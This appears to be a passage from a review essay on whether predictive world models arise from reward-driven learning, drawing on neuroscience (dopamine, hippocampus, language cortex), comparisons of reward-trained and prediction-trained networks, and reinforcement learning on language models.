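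The designers also chose the environments and rewards, the kind of network that represents the rule, and the number of free outputs. Most importantly, they gave each agent outputs that a learning rule trains toward targets, which makes those outputs well suited to prediction. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an outer loop can select what to predict, but weaker evidence that it would arrive at prediction from an unrestricted set of mechanisms.

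The rule's advantage also depends on the setting. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used the released Disco103 to train small agents on six tasks, including four Atari games in which the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. After 4 million steps, they beat agents trained with DQN, a standard hand-designed method, on two of the six. On Qbert they averaged 874 points to DQN's 409, but on Breakout they scored 1.6 to DQN's 9.2. The discovery process for DiscoRL had used larger agents that learned from images and trained for much longer, so this does not test the rule at its best.

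Gaspard also trained a new rule from scratch, using 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from randomly generated neural networks. The rule taught agents better than its untrained version did on all 26 games in the study, but it did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. The random games gave rewards at every step and lasted only 128 steps, so training on them may have done little to favor rules that handle distant rewards. Similarly, natural selection can favor only the kinds of prediction that help in the environments a species has lived in.

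### Dopamine as an error signal

If evolution has selected a learning rule based on prediction, the brain should contain signals that the rule uses. The best-known candidate is the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this activity behaves like the error δ in temporal difference learning, described earlier.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Without discounting, δ = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t). Before learning, all the values are zero, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. After learning, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the light. The juice is then fully expected, so δ is 1 − 1 = 0 when it arrives. If the juice fails to come, δ is −1. Dopamine neurons in monkeys showed the same pattern. They fired in a burst after unexpected juice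 and, once the monkeys had learned, after the signal that predicted it. They fired less than usual when expected juice did not arrive.

This is good evidence that the brain learns from errors in predicting reward. But in 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a rule by which the animal works backward from a reward to its likely causes. Even if the standard account is right, δ concerns only reward, so an animal that learned from δ alone would have no explicit target for predicting what it will see or hear next.

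### Hippocampal cells that fire earlier

Learning to predict reward may nevertheless change how the brain represents other things. In *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in seven mice over several weeks. A white square appeared on one side of a touchscreen, and the mouse touched it. A few seconds later, squares appeared on both sides, and the mouse had to touch the one on the opposite side from the first. It then ran to the back of the box for a drop of milkshake.

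The researchers tracked 1,814 neurons across sessions, and 225 of them responded to the reward. In 47 of these 225 (21 percent), the activity moved earlier over the weeks, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. In 28 of the 47, it moved so far that the neurons came to respond to the choice at the screen or the run to the milkshake. The number of reward cells whose activity moved later was no greater than expected by chance. Meanwhile, the hippocampus as a whole came to carry less information about the reward itself and more about the events leading up to it.

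To explain this, the team simulated 1,000 place cells along a path with a reward at the end. The temporal difference error changed both the value estimates and the positions at which the cells responded. As learning moved the error toward the start of the path, cells near the reward shifted in the same direction. The cells shifted only when the discount factor was above 0.1, which gave the value of later states enough weight.

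The match between the model and the mice is suggestive, but the researchers did not block dopamine to see whether the shift would stop, and most of the tracked reward cells did not shift significantly. Fang and Stachenfeld matched the hippocampus to a network trained on a separate predictive loss. Yaghoubi and colleagues' model offers an alternative in which errors in predicting value lead cells to anticipate reward, without a loss for predicting the next observation. Both learning rules could operate in the same brain.

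### Does the language cortex predict the next word?

Human language seems a promising place to look for a target other than reward, because every word a person hears could correct a prediction. Zador suggests that innate circuits in the language cortex (areas of the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that respond to language) may provide a scaffold on which a child quickly learns the words and grammar of a particular language. He does not claim that the scaffold includes a rule for predicting words.

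Most of the evidence for such a rule comes from comparing the brain with language models, networks trained to predict the next word. Researchers give the same text to a person and a model, fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to the person's brain activity, and test the fit on new text. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 models. On some sets of recordings, the best model accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to explain. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to fit the brain better, whereas performance on other language tasks did not show this relationship. But some models with random weights also fitted fairly well, so training on prediction could not fully explain the fit.

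Ariel Goldstein and colleagues looked for predictions of words before they were heard, using recordings from electrodes in nine people with epilepsy who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They reported in 2022 that activity just before a word began already carried information about that word, and that activity afterward reflected how surprising it was.

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed a different explanation for the match between language models and the brain. Predicting words forces a network to learn features of grammar and meaning that are useful for many purposes, and the brain may need the same features to understand speech. They found that how well features transfer to other language tasks explains their fit to the brain about as well as how well they predict words. They also found that, within a single model, the layers that best predicted the next word were not the ones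 that best fitted the brain. Their argument is a serious objection to treating a good fit as evidence that the brain and the model share an objective.

The objection does not directly explain Goldstein's result, because the signal came before the word. Schönmann and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025. Neighboring words are related, so brain activity that reflects only the words a person has already heard also carries some information about the next one. They found the same apparent signs of prediction in the sound of the speech, which cannot predict anything. Also in 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed language models through training and found that the link between predicting words and fitting brain activity faded once the models surpassed human proficiency.

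There is better evidence that the brain is sensitive to how predictable a word is. Unexpected words produce a larger electrical response about 400 milliseconds after they begin, and people take longer to read them. But both effects could occur without any specific forecast, because an unexpected word may simply be harder to combine with the rest of the sentence. Even if the brain does forecast words, it may not learn from the errors. Researchers can remove a predictive loss from an artificial agent and retrain it, but they have no comparable way to test what a child's brain learns from.

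## Whether reward-trained and prediction-trained networks have similar internals

If Antonello and Huth are right, language models match brain activity because both need features that are useful for many purposes. Networks trained for very different purposes might then develop similar internals. But it also seems plausible that their internals would differ, because MuZero's model can leave out anything that doesn't affect reward, while a network that predicts images has to keep much of that information.

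### Two expectations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training objective or type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall, because the hypothesis treats images and text as shadows of the same world.

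Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency gets stronger with size.

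They also prove convergence in an idealized world. Each event there has exactly one picture and one description, and a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its best features f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. Suppose ponds and frogs each make up 10 percent of observations. If they were unrelated, 1 percent of pairs would combine a pond with a frog in that order. If 4 percent do, the right-hand side is log 4 + c. A network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions would both learn this number, because it depends only on the events.

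The proof covers networks that learn what occurs together, which is a form of prediction, so it doesn't cover networks trained on reward. The argument that training on many tasks makes networks' internals similar could apply to reward-trained networks, but only if their tasks are varied. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one purpose may take shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also note that the convergence they see in vision and language has not yet appeared in robotics.

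The argument that reward-trained and prediction-trained networks differ internally is that training preserves only the information its objective requires. If so, a network trained on reward should contain a subset of what a network trained to predict observations contains, which is consistent with Ni and colleagues' proof about the features each objective requires.

### How much agreement the measurements show

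Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar internals. These networks were trained to classify, reconstruct or match images, not to earn reward.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision network represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and measured what share of the ten matched. The overlap with vision networks was greater for better language models. The highest score was 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

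Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that networks can look more alike by chance as they get wider or deeper. A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. Its expected score for unrelated features grows roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of inputs, so wider networks tend to score higher. Depth also raises scores because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances for a high score, and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304.

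To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated networks exceed only 5 percent of the time. A score s above τ becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and a lower score becomes zero. For example, if τ is 0.25, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.07.

The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the measure that counts shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not simply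 between local and global structure.

Even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. In a set of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbors are the nearest 1 percent, and they may have little in common with it because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million. The agreement score between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more images to choose from, a vision network might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of networks trained on the same type of data did not show this drop. Agreement between images and text also remained stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent instead of the nearest ten. Vision and language networks therefore share broad categories but arrange the contents of each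 category differently.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations. The shuffling test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the shared neighbors, but it can't rule out a shared bias, such as what people choose to photograph and write about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly points out that a network's representations depend partly on the inputs used for the comparison.

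We could not infer much about predictive models from coarse agreement of this kind. Two networks could both distinguish ponds from berry patches even if only one represented how likely a pond is to dry up.

### What a guarantee of matching memories requires

Nayebi proves a form of convergence that does apply to agents selected for doing well. The agents bet on the tests described earlier, such as "go to A and find food". For a given history, the right answer to a test is "yes" if the event's probability is at least ½ + γ, "no" if it is at most ½ − γ, and undecided in between. The margin γ sets how lopsided the odds must be to count. The answers to all the tests make up the history's profile. Two agents' memories must then match up to relabeling, under these conditions:

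- Both agents face the same tests, and their average regret approaches zero.
- Neither agent's memory separates histories that have the same profile.
- Any two histories with different profiles have opposite answers, one "yes" and one "no", on at least one test that the agents face.

Suppose a forager is back at its nest, which always looks the same, and remembers only which patch it visited yesterday, A or B, and whether it found food there. The two tests are whether it would find food at A and whether it would at B, and γ is 0.03. After food at A, the chances of finding food are 54 percent at A and 46 percent at B, so the answers are "yes" for A and "no" for B. After nothing at B, the chances are 72 and 28 percent, and the answers are the same. The other two histories reverse both answers. Any agent that meets the conditions has a memory with exactly two states, one for each patch.

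A forager trained to predict its chance of finding food has to distinguish 54 percent from 72 percent, so it needs four states. It could bet perfectly, but it violates the second condition. Its memory can be translated into the two-state one by merging states, but not the other way around. The two-state memory therefore keeps only a subset of the four-state memory's distinctions, as the case for divergence predicts.

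Nayebi doesn't measure how often trained networks meet the conditions, and the experiments described earlier suggest that many don't. Lambrechts and colleagues' agents still held information about variables that had no effect on reward, and Hennig and colleagues' larger networks apparently represented more than they needed to estimate value. Real agents also have some regret. The first condition excludes most comparisons between reward-trained and prediction-trained networks, since different objectives usually amount to different tests.

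A similarity analysis might miss that two networks contain exactly the same information under different labels. One agent could store four situations as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another could store them as 1, 4, 2 and 3. Each code translates exactly into the other, but they place different situations next to each other.

### Eight ways to train a rodent's vision

*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of objectives because it compares eight kinds of training for the same convolutional network design. The reward-trained network was the visual part of an agent that controlled a simulated rodent. The agent learned four tasks: climbing out of a bowl, jumping over gaps, searching a maze for orbs, and tapping an orb twice with a set delay between taps.

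The other networks learned from images recorded through the rodent's eyes as the agent explored. Four were trained with labels to predict the reward that followed an image, identify the rodent's task, estimate its orientation, or do all three. Of the three trained without labels, two compressed and reconstructed the image, and the third judged whether two images were consecutive, which is the unlabeled objective closest to predicting the future. The researchers also included untrained networks with random weights.

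Lindsay and colleagues showed every network 2,048 new images and compared the networks at four layers using representational similarity analysis. Many pairs of networks had similarity scores close to 1 in the first of these layers and near zero in the last. The researchers suggest that the objective has more influence on layers closer to the output.

On average, the reward-trained network was the least similar to the others, especially in the first three of four layers. Its best matches were mostly the networks that had learned to identify the task. This makes sense because the agent has to recognize which task it faces before it can choose what to do.

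The reward-trained network was also unusually sparse, meaning that each unit responded to relatively few images. The researchers measured this with

s = [1 − (Σr)² / (n Σr²)] / (1 − 1/n)

where r is a unit's response to each of n images. With four images, a unit that responds to only one scores 1, a unit that responds equally to two scores 0.67, and a unit that responds equally to all four scores 0. Different images therefore produced very different patterns in the reward-trained network, with correlations near zero or negative for most pairs.

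Its activity also varied in more independent directions. The table gives the average number of directions needed to account for 85 percent of the variation in the 128-unit last layer.

| What the network learned to do | Numbers it outputs | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Earn reward in four tasks | 38 | 22 |
| Reconstruct the image (standard method) | 12,288 | 10.67 |
| Reconstruct the image (variational method) | 12,288 | 8 |
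| Predict reward, task and orientation | 8 | 7 |
| Judge whether images are consecutive | 1 | 5.33 |
| Identify the task | 4 | 4.33 |
| Estimate orientation | 3 | 3.67 |
| Predict the next reward | 1 | 1.33 |

A network that reconstructs the image has to keep more of it than an agent that only needs to act, yet the reconstruction network's activity varied in half as many directions. This doesn't fit the simple expectation that training on reward preserves a subset of what training on prediction preserves. The number of directions measures how widely a network spreads its information, not how much it has. High dimensionality is also not a general sign of training on reward, since Obando-Ceron and colleagues found far more dimensions in an agent with predictive losses than in a simpler agent without them.

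The agent's 38 outputs, which move the rodent's body, don't seem to explain its 22 directions. Lindsay and colleagues tested this by training networks to copy the agent's actions. A network that received only images did very badly. One that also received signals about the position of the body did much better, but it learned not to use the images at all. Body signals alone explained about 40 percent of the variation in the actions. The agent needs vision for its tasks, so it probably uses it for slower decisions, such as which goal to pursue, through the recurrent networks that read the visual features.

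The untrained networks were fairly similar to the trained ones through most of the layers, and somewhat similar to a few of them in the last layer, so the design alone produces much of the similarity. The untrained networks also had high dimensionality in the last layer. Reward training may therefore have preserved this dimensionality, while the other objectives reduced it.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers had only one network trained on reward, but three copies of every other kind. Copies trained in the same way were very similar, which makes it less likely that the reward-trained network was a fluke. But those copies all learned from a fixed set of images, whereas an agent's experience depends on its own actions, so separately trained agents may vary more. The reward-trained network was also part of a larger system with memory and a sense of its body, so the experiment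 compares training systems that differ in more than their objective.

The networks may also share more information than their similarity scores indicate, because two networks can encode the same information in different ways. A linear classifier reading the last layer of the reward-trained network identified the task well, and it estimated orientation and predicted reward fairly well.

Lindsay and colleagues also compared the networks with recordings from five visual areas of the mouse cortex, made while the mice looked at natural scenes. The networks that matched best overall were the reward-trained one, the one that predicted reward, and the one that judged whether images were consecutive. One middle layer of the reward-trained network matched all five areas better than the average for any other kind of network, though some individual copies of the network that judged consecutive images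 did better in particular areas. Because three networks with quite different objectives matched the cortex about equally well, we can't tell from this comparison which objective shaped the cortex.

### Two agents that organize the same maze differently

Reward training also covers different objectives. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared DQN, which learns the value of each action, with PPO, a policy gradient method. The two agents' networks differed only in their output layers, and both agents learned to find the goal in a simulated copy of a labyrinth built for mice, with six successive forks on the way.

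Two states in such a maze can be alike because they are equivalent under a symmetry of the environment or because they share a best action. Consider a grid of four squares with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. The top-left and bottom-right squares are mirror images, each one step from the goal, but the agent has to move right from the first and up from the second. They are equivalent under a symmetry that swaps the actions as well as the squares. Other pairs of squares share a best action without being equivalent in this sense.

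The researchers recorded each network's activity for every position in the maze and compared pairs of positions. In DQN's network, positions related by a symmetry had similar activity, while positions that shared a best action mostly did not. In PPO's network, the pattern was reversed. This fits what each method has to distinguish, since symmetric positions have equal values but often need different actions. DQN still has to distinguish symmetric positions to choose an action, so its activity for them can be similar but not identical.

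Few pairs belonged to both groups. Only 2.4 percent of pairs were symmetric, while 30 percent shared a best action. Of the pairs that shared an action, 5 percent were also symmetric, so the symmetric pairs can't explain PPO's pattern. But 62 percent of the symmetric pairs shared an action, so DQN's network would show some similarity by action even if it responded only to symmetry.

DQN also reuses old experience repeatedly, while PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from current experience like PPO. They used a smaller maze, gave this agent extra reward for getting closer to the goal, and retrained the other two agents on the same maze. The third agent organized positions by symmetry, as DQN did, which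 is good evidence that this organization comes from learning values rather than from reusing old data.

This result is weaker evidence that DQN discovered the symmetry itself. Symmetric positions in this maze also have equal values, so a network that grouped positions by value alone would look the same. PPO's network also learned to estimate value, but less accurately than DQN's, and the policy seems to have dominated its shared layers.

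Value learning is a kind of prediction, so this is a fairly clean comparison between a network trained to predict and one trained mainly to choose actions. It suggests that the two objectives can produce different internals even when design, task and performance match. But the value-learning network predicts only future reward, and a network trained to predict the agent's next view might represent the maze in a third way.

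The pattern was less clear in other environments, where the researchers compared states with their mirror images. On a pole-balancing task, both networks grouped states by action, but only DQN's network also responded to mirrored states with similar activity. In the video game Pong, this effect in DQN's network was slight.

The difference may affect what an agent can reuse. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps and then moved them to another, testing all six ordered pairs of Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong. Compared with agents that started from scratch, DQN scored higher in five of the six pairs, though one of these gains was only 0.01 points, and PPO scored lower in five. DQN's one lower score was in Pong after training on Space Invaders, where the symmetry runs in a different direction. It scored 5.9, compared with 11.8 from scratch.

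Each result comes from three runs, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. DQN and PPO also differ in ways unrelated to symmetry that could affect transfer. The researchers describe the link as a correlation and suggest that training PPO with an added loss that makes it encode the symmetry would be a better test.

### Predicting moves and winning games

Board games offer a sharper contrast, because a network can be trained on the same game either to predict moves or to win. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict the next move in Othello. Its input was a list of moves, each naming one of 60 possible squares, such as A4. It was not given the board or the rules. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the moves in its training games were random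 but legal. The network still came to represent the state of the board, and the later paper found that this representation was linear.

AlphaZero learned chess by trying to win games against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes to look for concepts that human players use, from simple ones such as a passed pawn to an overall evaluation of the position. The probes recovered many of these concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, though they tended to recover them only partly. Probes can't show whether the network uses the information they recover.

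AlphaZero's concepts developed in an order that reflects the goal of winning. Early in training, its value estimate depended mainly on material, the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only much later. A second training run produced a very similar sequence, so these concepts were not an accident of one run.

Each network seems to have learned what its objective required. Othello-GPT had to track the board to determine which moves were legal, but strategy would not have helped, since nobody had chosen the moves in its training games to win. AlphaZero had to represent which player was ahead and why. It received the board as input, so finding the board in its activations would show nothing about what it had learned.

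The two networks therefore differ in game and input as well as objective, and the studies did not compare them directly. Othello-GPT is also an extreme case because it was trained on random moves. A network trained on strong players' moves would predict them better if it learned strategy, because those players' choices depend on it. Such a network might resemble AlphaZero more closely, although it would also have to predict the players' mistakes. A fair test would train two networks of the same design on the same game with the same input.

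### Where an agent goes

A network trained on reward usually collects its own data, and that data may make it differ from a predictor. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by keeping the objective the same and changing the behavior.

The agents moved through a simulated version of the same mouse labyrinth, a branching tree of 127 positions with water at one end point. Every agent had the same network, which learned to predict the next position and whether it would hold a reward. An exploring agent chose the action it predicted would be most informative. At each step, it had a probability p of switching to a reward-seeking mode, in which it headed for where it predicted reward. After reaching the water, it had to explore for at least seven steps.

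Agents with a higher p visited fewer branches and learned the maze's transitions less accurately. Their internal maps were also less organized by three measures: moving deeper into the maze shifted the network's activity less consistently in one direction, inward and outward journeys were more mixed together in the activity, and smooth paths through the maze became more crooked there. The agents that reached the water fastest had a p of only 0.025 to 0.05. Agents that sought reward more often than this relied on poor maps and didn't gather the experience to correct them.

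Shilova and colleagues then trained the same network separately on the recorded paths of individual mice. Training on paths from mice that spread their visits more evenly produced better organized maps in the network. The researchers had no recordings of brain activity, so they could not check whether the mice had similar maps. The result is also only an association, because the researchers did not control how the mice behaved.

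The experiment with simulated agents shows that a difference in behavior is enough to change a predictor's internals. So if a reward-trained agent's internals look less organized than a predictor's, the reason may be that the agent explored less. Lindsay and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training the other networks on images that the agent had generated. But the agent had learned from a stream of images that changed as its behavior improved, while the other networks learned from a fixed collection.

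### What a network learned first

The order of training can also have a lasting effect on a network's internals. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

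Within 10,000 updates, 16 of the 20 pairs reached at least 97 percent accuracy, with a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points between the two networks. The networks in each pair still disagreed on about 3 percent of images on average. Their internal difference, defined as one minus the average CKA of two layers, averaged 0.139. In a separate experiment, Mutlu continued the shared training of five pairs to 50,000 updates, and the difference had still not started to disappear, at 0.190.

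As with the rodent networks, the two members of a pair held similar information despite arranging it differently. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on their activations, with 500 labeled images of each digit, both gave almost the same accuracy. With only 50 images of each digit, one order had a small advantage. The arrangement can therefore affect how much data it takes to learn something new from the features.

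The main weakness is that Mutlu did not compare these pairs with networks that learned the digits in the same order but with different random choices during training. Such networks might also differ by 0.139, in which case the order would have no special importance. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the task was easy.

If the effect is general, it would be hard to avoid in reward-trained agents. Engineers usually shuffle a predictor's training data, but an agent sees the early parts of a game long before it plays well enough to reach the later ones. A reward-trained network could then differ from a prediction-trained one because it learned in stages, even if both objectives would eventually favor the same features.

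## Language models, which learn prediction first and reward second

In animals, selection for fitness came first, and prediction evolved because it improved fitness. Developers of large language models reverse this order by first training a network to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then using reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as solving math problems. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives a probability for every token that could come next.

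Pretraining directly trains a language model to predict, so a predictor in the finished model doesn't need to be explained as a means to reward. These models are better suited to studying what happens to a predictor when training switches from prediction to reward. The answer depends on the reward, because training on some rewards is equivalent to training on prediction.

### When a reward amounts to prediction

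Suppose that in some context, token A follows 60 percent of the time and token B follows 40 percent. A trainer could have the model sample a guess and give it a reward of 1 if the guess is correct. A model that always guesses A receives an average reward of 0.60. One that guesses in proportion to the true frequencies receives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This reward therefore pushes the model toward giving A a probability of 1, and its output then no longer shows that B is fairly common.

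The trainer could instead skip the guess and set the reward to the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. If the model gives A probability q, the average reward is 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q).

| Probability given to A | Average reward for a correct guess | Average log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.98 |
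| 0.99 | 0.598 | −1.85 |

The log-probability reward is highest on average when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. Pretraining maximizes this same reward, so a model trained on it is doing ordinary next-token prediction. A reward for correct guesses, like the fair bets described earlier, reveals only which outcome is more likely.

Rewarding a model's sampled guesses can reproduce ordinary prediction training if the reward has the right size. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct guess must earn 1/π, where π is the probability the model gave to that token, and a wrong guess must earn zero. Suppose the next token in the text is A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, but the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. It guesses A correctly 54 percent of the time, for a reward of 1/0.9, and B correctly 4 percent of the time, for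 a reward of 10. Multiplying frequency by reward gives an average pull of 0.6 toward A and 0.4 toward B, which matches the text, so the update lowers the probability of A. With a reward of 1 for either token, the pulls would be 0.54 and 0.04, and the update would raise the probability of A further. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) had already described prediction training as a special case of a policy gradient.

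When a question has only one right answer, it does no harm for a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that training on correctness maximizes some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. If the trainer samples until it gets correct answers and trains on those, the function is close to the logarithm. The choice of reward matters much more for ordinary text, where many continuations are acceptable.

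Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared rewarding correct answers with rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer, using models that write out their reasoning before answering math questions. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights always chose its most likely token, it got 42.7 percent of answers right after training on correctness and 43.3 percent after training on log-probability. But its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts the reference answers, was 13.9 after training on correctness and 2.2 after training on log-probability. A perplexity of 2.2 is like choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. In one test with a Qwen model, training on correctness raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9.

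The Llama model trained with the log-probability reward kept some probability on alternative answers, so when it sampled its answers, it got 34.7 percent right, compared with 41.4 percent for the model trained on correctness.

On long mathematical proofs, training with the log-probability reward became ordinary prediction training in practice as well as in theory. The reward's gradient has one part that reinforces helpful reasoning and another that directly raises the probability of the reference answer. The Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, leaving almost only the second part of the gradient. The model's final perplexity was 3.04, the same as after ordinary training on the proofs.

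### Rewarding a model for predicting text

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models on next-token prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about each next token before guessing it. The model made eight attempts per context, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the guess matched the start of the real continuation and 0 otherwise. The text came from 4,428 competition math problems and their solutions, and the researchers removed tokens that a smaller model predicted easily.

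| Method | Easy tokens | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, most likely token | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After reward training, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Reward training made reasoning helpful for a task it had previously hindered. The gain over taking the most likely token was about 3 to 4 points and required far more computation per token. These figures measure only whether the guess was right. A model that always guessed A in the 60/40 example would score higher than one that sampled in proportion, so the results don't show whether the trained model's probabilities improved.

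Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, rewarded the reasoning for improving the probability instead. If x is the true next token, the reward for a thought c is

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't reason. A thought that raises the probability of the true token from 0.25 to 0.5 earns log 2, or about 0.69, and one that lowers the probability earns a negative reward. On average, the reward equals the reduction in prediction loss. Training changes the probability of each thought according to its reward, and the loss has no separate term for ordinary prediction.

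After this training, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 36.0 on a set of math and science tests, up from 30.3. Continued ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. A Nemotron model with 12 billion weights rose from 42.8 to 61.3. Much of that increase was in science, where the average rose by 23 points. The advantage shrank to 6 points after both versions had gone through the same later training, so ordinary methods could supply most of what the new reward had added.

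Hatamizadeh and colleagues object that Dong and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model, so it was unclear whether the method would help a base model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also started from pretrained models.

Later variants extend the target beyond one token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning its way to the next segment of unlabeled text. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) compares a generated continuation with the real one, using exact matches, the similarity of the network's activations, or both. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticizes the approach because text, unlike a math question, has many valid continuations. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) notes that the rewards in three of these methods still come from next-token likelihood or correctness. These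 methods change how the model arrives at a prediction but keep prediction as the outer objective.

### Language from reward alone

No one appears to have produced a general-purpose language model from task reward alone. Han, Pari and colleagues want to replace prediction with reward at the start of training, but even they consider this infeasible on natural language (*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, 2025). With a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular ten-token sentence at random is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Many other sentences might also earn the reward, but they would still be extremely rare, and the model can't learn from reward until it produces one.

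Learning from reward alone is much easier to start in Go than in language, because even random players finish their games and one of them wins. On a small board, Han and colleagues found that an agent trained only on reward did better than one that first learned to imitate expert moves. They propose starting language models on reward alone too, using artificial tasks with few tokens, then gradually making the tasks more like natural language.

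The closest attempts replaced the usual training method but kept a target close to prediction. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues rewarded a network for each word that made its sentences harder to tell from real news, as judged by a second network trained on real sentences. The first network reached a perplexity of 154, compared with 42 for ordinary prediction training and 5,725 for random output. Some versions of the system used word representations already trained on other text.

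*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) trained a small recurrent network from random weights by testing up to about a million variations at a time. The network needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 8 for random guessing and 3.58 for a different network trained with gradients. The experiment shows that an evolutionary method can train a predictor. It doesn't show that selection for something else would produce one, because fitness here was the accuracy of the predictions.

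Communication is a more natural source of reward. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli et al., 2025), one network summarized a passage for another, which then answered a question about the passage. The first network earned more reward for better answers. When it had only a little pretraining, its reward never rose and its messages became nonsense. A fully pretrained network could do the task, but when long messages were penalized, it dropped words such as "the" and "of". None of the experiments improved the network's grammar.

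A language model may need only a little training in prediction before reward training can improve it. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, saved copies of a model with 1 billion weights throughout its pretraining on 50 billion tokens and trained them on reward for solving math problems. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, reward training raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2 to 18 percent. Results from early copies were unreliable, however. An earlier account of the work, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), explains that some runs barely improved and that the researchers reported the best of four runs.

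The content of pretraining also mattered. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the gain from reward much more than making the model four times as large did. If a predictor already produces some correct solutions, reward can reinforce them.

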